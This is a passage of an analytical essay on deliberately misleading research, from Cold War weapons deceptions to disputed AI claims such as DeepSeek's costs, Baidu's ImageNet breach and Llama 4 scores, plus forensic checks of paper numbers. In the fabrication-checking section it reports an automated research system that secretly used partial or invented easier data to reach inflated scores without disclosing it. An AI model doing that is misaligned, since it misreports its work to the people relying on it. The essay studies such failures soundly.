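Merlin left the plans in a mailbox in Vienna in early 2000 and never heard back from Iran. Risen suggested in his 2006 book, *State of War*, that the operation might have helped Iran. The CIA strongly disputes this, according to The Columbian's *Imprisoned ex-CIA officer loses appeal of leak conviction*. Common Dreams (2015), whose writer sat through the trial, finds no evidence that Iran's government took the bait. The case therefore provides evidence only of what American experts could do with the plans, not of what Iranian experts did with them.

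Whether supplying flawed plans is worth the risk depends on how likely the recipient is to repair them. Suppose the plans delay a recipient by two years if it builds from them unaware, but save it three years if it finds and repairs the flaws. They delay the recipient on average only if the chance of repair is below 40%. The three-month result doesn't show how likely Iran was to repair the plans, but it suggests that the CIA could not safely treat that chance as zero.

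Planted designs can also mislead people who were never the target. Common Dreams quotes a warning that hostile intelligence agencies could plant a "smoking gun" in Iran for international nuclear inspectors to find. According to a 2015 Department of Justice court filing, the CIA used the programme against other countries as well. An inspector who found one of those designs could mistake it for evidence of a real bomb project.

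### A real nerve agent that could not become a weapon

The material that Operation Shocker passed to the Soviet Union was closer to selective disclosure than fabrication. The operation centred on Joseph Cassidy, an American army sergeant. In C-SPAN's *Cassidy's Run* (2000), David Wise, the journalist who uncovered the case, explains how the FBI arranged for Cassidy to meet a Soviet military intelligence officer in 1959. The officer played volleyball on Thursday nights at a YMCA near the White House, so Cassidy joined in. For six months, Cassidy sat on the steps in uniform after each game, until the officer invited him to dinner.

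Intelligence services distrust volunteers, since any of them may be a plant. The Soviets trusted Cassidy because they thought they had found him. It also helped that he worked from 1962 to 1969 at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, where the Americans developed nerve agents, and handled the laboratory's files.

Most of what Cassidy gave the Soviets was genuine. Over 21 years he passed on about 45,000 pages of secret documents, each approved by the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. They included the formula for a nerve agent called GJ. The agent was real and very deadly, but American scientists had given up on it because it was too unstable to store in a weapon. The Americans left out that conclusion, hoping the Soviets would spend years and a lot of money trying to make the agent useful.

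The same method would suit a misleading paper. An author could publish a true result and leave out the later finding that made it worthless. A reader who repeated the original experiment would get the reported answer and would discover the problem only by attempting the next step.

No public evidence shows that the Soviets worked on GJ. Soviet chemists later developed Novichok, a family of agents that Wise describes as ten times more powerful than anything in the American arsenal. According to his publisher's summary, the ploy "could have spurred Moscow" to create them. That might have happened if chemists had learned something useful while trying to stabilise GJ, or if news of American progress had won them a bigger budget. But the Soviet Union already had a large nerve-agent programme, and nobody has traced Novichok to Cassidy's documents.

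Wise based his account on some 450 interviews, including many with Cassidy. The army first told him it had no record of the case, then admitted it had a file but refused to release it. Kirkus Reviews thought he worked hard to make the story more spectacular than it was. His evidence is good on how the Americans ran the deception but weak on how it affected Soviet research.

### False reports of a secret germ programme

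A related American deception may have encouraged the Soviet Union to build more of the weapons that the United States was trying to ban. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that the FBI and the army had been misleading the Soviets about chemical and biological research since 1965. After Nixon announced the end of the American offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing the work.

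The rest of the government did not know about the messages. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. At the end of 1971 the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. In April 1972 the two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such work, and the Soviet Union violated it from the day it came into force in 1975.

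Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former CIA analyst, drew attention to the possible connection. His article *Polyakov's Run* (2000) concerns Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the Americans and passed false reports to Moscow. According to Ramsay's *Cold War Stories*, Garthoff told a Princeton conference in 2001 that an FBI and army deception involving Cassidy may have spurred the Soviets to make more lethal chemical and biological agents. Leitenberg mentions only "a double agent", so it is uncertain which man carried which message.

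The reports were easy to believe. *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes a talk in which Leitenberg explained that Soviet officials were already convinced the Americans would cheat, because they would have cheated in the Americans' position. The Americans also tied the lie to a real weapons test that the Soviets had observed in the Pacific. The Soviets could not easily check the lie because the two governments had removed on-site inspection from the draft treaty.

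The lie was also hard to take back because, as Wellerstein suggests, the Soviets were unlikely to believe an announcement that part of their intelligence had been invented. Soviet intelligence never located the supposed American programme, which should have made the Soviets doubt that it existed. But they hid much of their own work in a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, and may have assumed that the Americans were hiding theirs equally well.

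Epstein (1982), in *Disinformation*, argued that the agent code-named Tophat, who was Polyakov, had been under Soviet control all along. If so, and if Polyakov was the channel for the story, Moscow would have known that it came from the FBI and could have taken it as a sign that no secret programme existed. Epstein's main evidence was that Tophat and another agent had made Soviet chemical weapons research look far behind, while equipment captured in the 1973 Arab–Israeli war suggested that it was ahead. However, an honest spy could have been wrong, and Blakemore describes Polyakov as America's most trusted source on the Soviet military for nearly 25 years.

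### Would the Soviet programme have grown anyway?

Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's 2012 history of the Soviet programme, which took them more than a decade, is more guarded than Garthoff. They call the deception "a horrendous mistake", but according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, they say only that it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. Their most specific claim, quoted in the Bangor Daily News, is that the false reports "may have led to the massive expansion" of the anthrax part of the programme.

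Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He based this on interviews with former officials and senior weapons scientists, and noted that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the American reports. Those papers are weak evidence, because officials wrote them at least 15 years after the decision. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the papers would mention the reports if the reports had mattered in 1971, and no chance if they hadn't. Then the lack of any mention should reduce a 50% probability that the reports mattered only to about 44%. The interviews are better evidence, though former officials may not remember, or may not want to admit, that the Americans fooled them.

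The Soviet programme began in 1928, more than 40 years before the false messages, and it also had plenty of support at home. Trofim Lysenko's followers had suppressed Soviet genetics for a generation with Stalin's support. By 1971 the field was recovering, and biologists saw a modern weapons programme as a way to rebuild it. Leitenberg also criticises the Pentagon for publishing genuine technical details of its biological munitions, which the Soviets apparently copied. Soviet weapons show clearer traces of these true reports than of the false ones.

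The weapons fit poorly with the idea that the Soviets were answering an American threat. Leitenberg finds that the weapons' delivery systems could not reach the continental United States, and that the likely targets were in Europe and China. But the leadership approved the expansion within months of the last false messages, and a government can exaggerate a foreign threat to justify a programme it wants for other reasons. A report of American cheating would have helped anyone in Moscow arguing for more money, even if they only half believed it.

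The deception probably did not cause the Soviet Union to break the treaty, but it could have made one part of the Soviet programme larger. Even a small effect would mean the operation did more harm than good, since nobody has identified anything the United States gained by pretending to continue a germ programme it had just given up. In the race models, news of a rival's progress can discourage a competitor that thinks it has fallen too far behind. The Soviets had no reason to think they were that far behind, and they already had laboratories ready to expand.

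### Rigged tests and missile signals

A deception can also be meant to provoke a rival. In 1983 the US Army planned to rig the first two of four tests of an interceptor designed to hit ballistic missiles in flight. According to *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), a report by GAO, Congress's investigative office, the aim was to deceive the Soviet Union and influence arms control talks. The plan did not affect the results of either test.

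A year earlier, the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says* relayed a more dramatic allegation from the *New York Times*. Four unnamed former officials said that the Pentagon had rigged the 1984 test, and that the deception helped persuade Moscow to spend tens of billions of dollars on countermeasures. The GAO found no evidence that the Pentagon had deceived Congress about the fourth test, which the Pentagon reported as a success. Moscow's spending may have been a reaction to Reagan's public commitment to missile defence. The allegation also shows that faking a public test risks misleading the American legislators who fund the programme, because they see the same results as the Soviets.

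The officials who described the plan would have considered Soviet spending on countermeasures a success, but Soviet spending on anthrax was a disaster. A deceiver who exaggerates its progress needs the rival to waste money, but has little control over whether the rival builds something useless or dangerous.

The Soviet Union may have tried the opposite deception, making its missiles look worse than they were. During the 1960s, American stations intercepted nearly all the data that Soviet missiles transmitted during tests, and analysts used it to estimate the missiles' accuracy. The analysts failed to notice that the Soviets were developing missiles with multiple warheads, accurate enough to destroy American missiles in their silos. Epstein reports that a later reanalysis suggested the Soviets had deliberately distorted the transmissions.

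In 1982, American intelligence officials were still arguing about whether the Soviets had falsified their missile test transmissions. The analysts had tended to underestimate Soviet engineers and may have misunderstood how the Soviets measured accuracy, so they could have underestimated the missiles' accuracy even with genuine data. The underestimate therefore doesn't show whether the Soviets cheated. To find out, the analysts would have needed an independent measurement to compare with the transmissions, such as radar tracking of where the warheads landed.

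## Misleading claims about AI so far, and what is known of their motives

No publicly known case in AI is comparable to the Cold War operations. No government or laboratory has publicly admitted publishing false AI research to mislead a rival, no investigation has shown that one did, and no government seems to have officially accused another of it.

This is only mildly reassuring, because such operations can stay secret for decades. The false reports about American germ weapons stopped in 1971, but Garthoff didn't draw attention to them until around 2000. Weiss described his scheme for sabotaging stolen technology only 14 years after he proposed it. A deception from the early 2020s could easily still be secret.

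Few analysts have warned of deliberately misleading AI research publications. GovCIO's opinion piece *The DeepSeek Saga Analyzed as a Cognitive Weapon* comes close, urging American intelligence agencies to do more about disinformation concerning AI. In the *Intelligence Rising* games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players running AI companies stressed safety to governments but then often neglected it internally. Regulators may therefore be as likely a target of misleading claims as rivals are.

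States try to influence what foreigners think about AI. AIFlow's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) summarises an OpenAI report on China-linked campaigns about data centres, trade agreements and AI regulation. Those campaigns targeted the public, which is easier to influence than a rival laboratory that can run its own experiments.

### Accusations against DeepSeek

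The closest thing to a public accusation concerns DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025. According to Fortune (2025), DeepSeek said it had made R1 in two months for under $6 million, using older Nvidia chips and others weakened to comply with American export rules. Fortune also reported that several experts thought this misleading or untrue. Al Jazeera's *China’s DeepSeek faces questions over claims after shaking up global tech* quotes Palmer Luckey, founder of the virtual reality company Oculus, as calling the budget "bogus" and saying that a Chinese hedge fund was pushing it "to slow investment in American AI startups".

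Luckey alleged a deliberate attempt to make rivals invest less, but nobody seems to have produced a document or witness to support him. He also suggested two other motives, profiting from bets against American companies and hiding breaches of sanctions. Either could explain a false figure without any plan to slow American research. The figure may not have been false, since DeepSeek stated in its paper on the underlying model that the reported training cost excluded earlier experiments.

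American officials have made other accusations against DeepSeek. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, pointed to evidence that it had spent far more than reported, according to Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar flags report questioning DeepSeek's cost of developing AI models*. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) alleges that the company passed American users' data to the Chinese Communist Party and trained its model on unlawfully obtained material. In June 2025, a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025) described growing scepticism in Washington, where some thought DeepSeek's capabilities might have been exaggerated.

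None of these is an allegation that someone published false research to mislead a rival. The capabilities were also the easiest part to check. Alexandr Wang, who ran the American company Scale AI, doubted DeepSeek's account of its chips but said his company's tests had confirmed that R1 could compete with the best American models.

A government can also wrongly suspect deception. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, warned that it would be "a great mistake" to dismiss DeepSeek's achievements as theft and propaganda, as quoted by Tech Policy Press. An official who did so might miss a real improvement in efficiency. American intelligence made a similar mistake when it distrusted genuine German physics papers.

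A later dispute concerns distillation, the training of one model on the answers of another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says that Chinese laboratories have distilled the company's models, and that people wrongly take the laboratories' rapid progress as proof that export controls don't work. A White House memorandum issued on 23 April 2026 makes a similar complaint. According to the summary in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), the memorandum says that distilled models do not fully replicate the originals but can match them on selected benchmarks at lower cost.

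If these accounts are right, a developer could report its score and cost correctly and still mislead rivals, who would credit its own methods for results that depended on another company's model. But distillation saves money, so a developer could use it without intending to deceive anyone. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter. VentureBeat notes that the company is a leading advocate of restricting chip sales to China and made the accusation while Washington was debating those restrictions.

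### A disputed Huawei model

In July 2025 the Chinese company Huawei faced an accusation relevant to the same debate. Huawei had described its Pangu Pro MoE as the first large-scale model built entirely on its own Ascend chips. If Ascend chips can train strong models from scratch, export controls on American chips will hold China back less. Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, had already treated an earlier Pangu model, trained on 8,192 Ascend processors, as important evidence that Chinese chips could train such models.

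On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), which suggests that Huawei's Pangu Pro derives from Qwen, a family of models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The method measures how widely the parameters vary in each layer of a model's attention mechanism, which relates words in a text to one another. Across the layers, these measurements form a curve that further training changes very little. Nvidia's Nemotron, for example, has almost the same curve as the Meta model it is based on. The curves of most pairs of models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. According to Zhang (2025), the correlation between Pangu Pro and the Qwen model was 0.927, and Huawei's published code contained an Alibaba copyright notice.

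Huawei denied the accusation the next day, saying it had developed Pangu Pro itself and had not started from anyone else's model, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) reports that a former employee has also claimed that Huawei reused parts of Qwen.

The copyright notice is weak evidence, because developers often legitimately reuse open-source code without copying a model's parameters. The correlation is stronger evidence, though two models with similar designs might resemble each other somewhat. If Huawei did start from Qwen, rivals who believed its account would overestimate what Ascend chips can train from scratch. Even then, the engineers might have used Qwen only to save time.

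The accuser's motive is also unknown. Zhang reports that the unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. A competitor could plant a false accusation as easily as a false paper. Anyone can check this accusation by repeating the comparison, because both companies released their models' parameters.

### Baidu's extra attempts at ImageNet

The best-documented case of a distorted AI result dates from 2015, when the Chinese company Baidu reported a record on ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs identify objects in photographs. Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58%, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft (The Register, 2015).

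ImageNet's organisers kept the correct answers secret and let each group submit results at most twice a week, so that nobody could keep adjusting a system until it fitted the test. ImageNet (2015) found that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the rule would have allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 of them in one five-day period in March.

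Luck alone could have produced much of Baidu's lead of 0.22 percentage points over Google. On the test's 100,000 images, the measured error rate of a system with a true error rate of 4.6% would typically be off by about 0.07 points. If Baidu had submitted 200 equally good systems with unrelated errors, the best score would have been about 0.18 points better than the systems' true error rate. Real submissions from one team share many of their errors, which reduces the effect of luck. But the engineers could also use each score to decide what to change next, which would make the result more misleading.

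The breach lasted five and a half months before the organisers contacted Baidu on 17 May 2015. Two days later ImageNet announced that a group had broken the rule, and on 2 June the organisers named Baidu. According to Chen, the company first called the breach an "honest mistake". It then held an inquiry, and a reposted letter from Baidu (2015) to its staff says that the team's leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit. Baidu dismissed him, and CIO's *Baidu fires researcher involved in AI contest flap* (2015) reports that the company had found that the breach was deliberate.

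There is therefore good evidence that someone deliberately broke the rule, but much less about whom he hoped to impress. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) attributes the cheating to a wish to make exaggerated marketing claims. A record that beat Google and Microsoft would have appealed to customers and recruits. The two rivals would have read it too, but no public evidence suggests that Baidu wanted to change what they did.

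### Llama 4 and the choice of scores

A company can get a similar advantage without breaking a limit on submissions. LMArena, a public leaderboard, shows visitors two unnamed models' answers to the same question and ranks the models by the visitors' votes. When Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, it advertised a score that put one of them second. The announcement said the score came from an experimental chat version, which was not the version people could download. Users noticed the difference within days, and the downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

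*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025), published later that month, found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately on LMArena and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. LMArena's operators disputed parts of the analysis and denied that companies submitting fewer models were at an unfair disadvantage.

Choosing the best of 27 scores inflates the result even if every vote is honest. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good and chance typically moves each score by 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Some of Meta's versions were probably better than others, so part of any gain from choosing among them would have been real. But a reader who doesn't know how many versions a company tested can't tell how much to subtract from the score to correct for chance.

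Meta denied having trained its models on test questions. Nine months after the release, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, provided more evidence about intent. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes him as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit", and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If so, each score could have been accurate while readers credited one model with the strengths of several. This is one former executive's account, although LeCun had been senior enough to know. Branford and Kraft less precisely call it admitted manipulation.

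Branford and Kraft also discuss FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems on which OpenAI reported a striking score for its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had agreed with its maker, Epoch AI, to keep the funding secret until the o3 announcement. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Critics learned of the funding within about a month. Readers who knew about the arrangement would have had reason to trust the score less, though none of this shows that it was wrong.

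In both cases the obvious audience was customers and investors. Rivals could quickly correct the false impression of Llama 4 because they could download the model.

### The paper on scientific discovery that MIT disavowed

A paper can also mislead people about how useful AI is in general. In November 2024 a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. According to The Decoder, the paper described an American company with more than 1,000 researchers, where teams using an AI tool produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations than teams without it.

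Futurism notes that *The Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered the results, and that the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu called the paper "fantastic". Acemoglu and another prominent MIT economist, David Autor, had supported it, though neither was an expert on materials. *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted* says that someone with experience in computational materials science noticed serious problems and told Acemoglu, who alerted MIT.

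MIT reviewed the paper in early February 2025, about three months after it appeared, and disavowed it publicly in May. In MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record*, Acemoglu and Autor say they have "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". By then the paper was well known among people who study AI and science, although no journal had published it.

MIT kept the outcome of its review confidential, citing student privacy law and its own policy, so it has not said publicly where the data came from or why the paper was wrong. Nothing connects the paper with a company or state that wanted to mislead a competitor. Even so, a materials company that believed the 44% figure might have bought AI tools hoping for a similar gain, and a government might have expected rivals with such tools to pull ahead in materials science.

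### Announced secrecy, and the cryptography findings

Laboratories more often limit what rivals know by withholding results. DeepMind's embargo on some papers has a competitive purpose, but other restrictions have mixed motives. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave both competition and safety as reasons for leaving out the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered, but they knew from this notice that the report was incomplete.

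The newest example concerns weaknesses that AI has found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to the summary in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the agency also wanted a small team to handle any further work in coordination with it.

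The companies replied on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

A foreign government can learn from these reports that there is something to find, which is more than Flerov could learn from the missing fission papers. But it doesn't know how serious the findings are. It may believe the reassurance and keep using a system that the Americans can break, or distrust it and spend heavily replacing systems that are still sound. The companies could prove that they had broken a particular system without explaining how, for example by decrypting a message that an independent expert had chosen,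 but every attacker would then know where to look.

Either concern for the public or an American wish to keep an advantage in spying would explain the restrictions. Both motives call for much the same secrecy at first, but later a government concerned with protecting the public would want vulnerable systems repaired everywhere, while an intelligence agency might prefer to leave foreign ones unrepaired. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

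### Two statements from Google DeepMind

Honest statements can leave a rival uncertain too. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up the company's AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI was writing most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

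The next month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, seemed to say the opposite. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

Both statements could be true. Suppose the index has been rising by 10 points a year, but advances are getting harder, so it would have risen only 7 points this year without AI. If AI adds the other 3, the index still rises by 10, and DeepMind can correctly report no speed-up even though Kavukcuoglu can correctly say that AI produced almost a third of the gain. The two may also have been talking about different things, since a laboratory can release models more often without improving them faster over the year. Or the situation may have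 changed in the weeks between the report and the interview.

A competitor might see no reason to hurry after reading only the October report, but might fear that DeepMind was about to pull away after reading only the interview. DeepMind could settle the question by comparing similar projects done with and without AI help and giving the dates and index for each.

Two people answering slightly different questions is a simpler explanation for the two statements than deception. The statements would also suit a company that wanted to look slow to regulators and fast to investors, but such a company would probably expect the two audiences to compare them, since both were public.

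### Telling error, hype and strategy apart

An honest mistake, an attempt to impress investors and a plan to mislead a rival can all produce the same false paper. Unsupported claims about AI can arise without any thought of a rival. Thais traces them partly to badly designed tests and partly to funders whose expectation of quick results encourages researchers to exaggerate how fast and how original their work is.

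AI has made unintended errors easier to produce. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes a test of nine AI agents that together wrote 135 research papers. Reviewers found integrity defects in 114, and only three agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review. As more laboratories use AI to write papers, a false result will be weaker evidence that a person meant to deceive.

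Whether a false claim makes its author look better or worse is a useful clue to the motive. Hype makes its author look better, as did the claims about ImageNet and Llama 4. A false paper that makes a laboratory look weak or slow is harder to explain as marketing, which leaves error or strategy. The laboratory's later work can help distinguish these. If it reports that a method failed but keeps using that method to build its best models, the report was probably not an honest mistake.

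The table uses invented numbers to show how these clues combine. Of 1,000 false papers, 50 are attempts to deceive a rival and the rest are mistakes. Half of each group makes the author look weaker. Within that half, 5% of the mistaken authors and 80% of the deceivers then act as if they believed the opposite of what they published.

| False papers | Error | Hype | Deception of a rival | Share that are deception |
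|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 600 | 350 | 50 | 5% |
| Those that make the author look weaker | 300 | 0 | 25 | 8% |
| Those whose authors also act on the opposite belief | 15 | 0 | 20 | 57% |

Even with both clues, there is a large chance of innocent error. For instance, one team in a company may not have read another's paper. Stronger evidence would be a record showing that the authors knew the true result before they published, together with a message discussing how a rival would react. The record would rule out error, and the message would suggest strategy rather than hype. An author's response to criticism is less informative. Honest researchers usually share their data and correct the paper, but some may stall out of embarrassment, just as a deceiver would.

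Outsiders can often find a false claim, but they usually need insiders to learn why somebody made it. ImageNet's organisers counted Baidu's submissions, and Baidu's inquiry established that the team leader had ordered them. Users spotted the two versions of Llama 4, and LeCun described the choice of scores only after leaving Meta. In a secret state project, an insider who talked could go to prison and the government could classify the records, so evidence of intent would probably take much longer to appear, as it did with Operation Shocker.

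## Checking a paper's numbers for signs of fabrication

Outsiders who can't question a laboratory's staff can still check whether the numbers in its paper are possible and consistent with one another. They need only the paper, so a rival can do this without the author knowing.

### Scores that cannot occur

The simplest check is the GRIM test (short for granularity-related inconsistency of means), which Nicholas Brown and James Heathers published in 2017 to find errors in psychology papers. It works because an average of whole numbers can take only certain values. Suppose a company reports that its model scored 73.4% in a single run on a benchmark of 30 questions, with one point for each right answer. A model with 22 right answers scores 73.3%, and one with 23 scores 76.7%. No score in between is possible, so either the number is wrong or the company has left something out of its description.

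A paper that reports a score that looks impossible for the number of questions has often left out how the score was calculated. AI developers commonly run a short benchmark many times and report the average. A single run of a 30-question benchmark can't produce a score of 73.4%, but 64 runs produce 1,920 answers, and 1,409 correct answers give 73.4%. A reader should therefore find out the number of runs before suspecting fabrication. Partial marks or dropped questions can also produce scores that look impossible.

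The test becomes less useful as the number of answers grows. With 30 answers, only 31 of the 1,001 scores from 0.0% to 100.0% can occur, so a score picked at random would fail the test about 97% of the time. With 500 answers, about half of the scores can occur, and with 1,000 or more, all of them can.

A related test, GRIMMER, checks whether a reported standard deviation is possible given the average and the number of results, according to the documentation of scrutiny, a package for the statistics language R. The standard deviation measures how far results typically lie from their average. The same reasoning works for repeated runs of a benchmark. If a developer runs the 30-question benchmark five times, the scores are either all equal or differ by at least one question, which is 3.3 percentage points. The smallest standard deviation above zero is then 1.3 or 1.5 points, depending on the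 formula. A paper that reports a standard deviation of 0.4 points for those five runs contains an error.

Low variation is weaker evidence of fabrication when it is surprising but possible. On a 30-question test, the score of a model with the same 73% chance of getting each question right would typically vary by about 8 points from run to run. A model that always gets 20 questions right, always gets six wrong and has even odds on the other four would have the same average score, but it would vary by only 3.3 points. Readers would need the results for each question to know how much variation to expect.

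Some scores are suspicious because they are too high. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately made 20% or 30% of a task's test answers wrong, then gave the task to automated research systems. A model that had learned the task perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. One of the systems, The AI Scientist v2, reported 97% or more in four of 20 runs. It had used only part of the data or made up an easier dataset, and its papers did not always disclose this. Many public benchmarks also contain wrong answers, so a nearly perfect score can indicate that a model was trained on the test answers.

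### The computing behind DeepSeek-V3

Readers can check a claim about training compute with a rule of thumb. For each token in the training data (a word or part of a word), a model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to learn from its error. Training compute is therefore roughly:

6 × parameters × tokens

DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so the smaller number is the right one here. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.664 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips for pre-training, the main stage. The rule gives:

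6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip over 2.664 million chip-hours. An H800 can in theory do about 990 trillion with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for part of the work. 340 trillion is feasible, though training runs never reach the theoretical maximum. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted similar figures with its own formulas, 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours.

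DeepSeek's smaller figures also agree with one another. It reports 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or 3.7 days on its 2,048 chips. Multiplying that rate by the 14.8 trillion training tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2.664 million chip-hours. The exact match suggests that DeepSeek calculated the total from the rounded rate, in which case the total adds no evidence for the rate.

A feasible figure can still be false. If DeepSeek had really used twice as many chip-hours as it reported, each chip would have averaged about 170 trillion operations per second, which is slow but possible. If it had used half as many, the average would have been about 690 trillion, which would be hard to achieve but not clearly impossible with 8-bit numbers. The check therefore can't expose a figure falsified by a factor of two, but it could expose a claim of 0.5 million chip-hours, which would need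 more than 1,800 trillion operations per second.

The check also relies on the number of training tokens DeepSeek reported. Outsiders can count V3's parameters because it is an open-weight model, but they have no way to count the tokens it was trained on. Records of chips and electricity would be better evidence.

### What $5.576 million paid for

DeepSeek calculated V3's $5.576 million training cost by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an H800. Those chip-hours cover pre-training, plus 119,000 to train the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for later training.

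The figure leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips, as well as the earlier experiments that DeepSeek said it had excluded. If an H800 cost $30,000, a competitor would have to spend about $61 million on its own 2,048 chips before it could start. The rental price is a reasonable way to value one training run, but a poor guide to what a new competitor would need to spend.

Many readers nevertheless took $5.6 million as the price of building a leading model. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, compares it with an estimate of $50–100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and concludes that DeepSeek was far more efficient. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar comparison with about $100 million for GPT-4o. These comparisons are fair only if both companies' figures cover the same expenses. Others attached the number to the wrong model. Fortune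 gave "two months" and "under $6 million" for R1, but these match DeepSeek's figures for V3, the earlier model on which it built R1.

Automated fact-checkers can get this figure wrong too. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) gives an example in which an AI model checked a statement that V3 had used "2,788M" chip-hours for $5.6 million. The model correctly flagged the hours as a thousand times too high. Dividing the cost by the hours would also have revealed the mistake, since it gives a rent of a fifth of a cent per chip-hour. But the model also described the cost as an outside estimate that was not in DeepSeek's paper. The paper does contain it, and a human reviewer still marked the answer as right.

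### The Chinchilla paper's error margins

Outsiders found a subtler error in one of the most influential papers on training compute, a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. The team trained over 400 models to work out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training data. They concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. Researchers usually call the study the Chinchilla paper, after the model the team then trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

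One of the team's three methods fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L measures how badly the model predicts text after training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from their data. The best model size then grows in proportion to computing power raised to the exponent a = β / (α + β). Hoffmann's team reported that a lay between 0.454 and 0.455.

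Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to repeat the calculation in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the data, but the original paper charted the models in a vector graphic, which stores the position and colour of each point. They recovered 245 points, set aside five outliers and fitted the formula again. Their interval for *a* was about 0.05 wide, 50 times as wide as the published one.

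Error margins shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval 50 times narrower requires 2,500 (50²) times as many observations. Hoffmann's team would have needed about 600,000 training runs to get an interval that narrow. The published formula was also inconsistent with the rest of the paper, since it implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter rather than 20.

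A software setting caused the paper's impossibly small error margins, which are what a suspicious reader would expect from invented data. One of the paper's lead authors explained that their program had averaged the errors when it should have added them up, which made it stop before it found the best fit. It also stopped early each time it repeated the fit to measure the uncertainty, so the estimates barely moved from their starting values and looked far more consistent than they were. The team had also rounded one constant from 0.2849 to 0.28, which biased the formula's predictions.

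The paper's main conclusion still held. When Besiroglu and colleagues fitted the formula properly, it gave about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods.

Besiroglu and colleagues might have misread the chart. Sun and Xiao (2026) addressed this possibility in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, using a program that reads such charts automatically and much more precisely. From 115 points in another chart in the original paper, they got an interval 0.045 wide, still more than 40 times the published width.

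### Copied data and invented references

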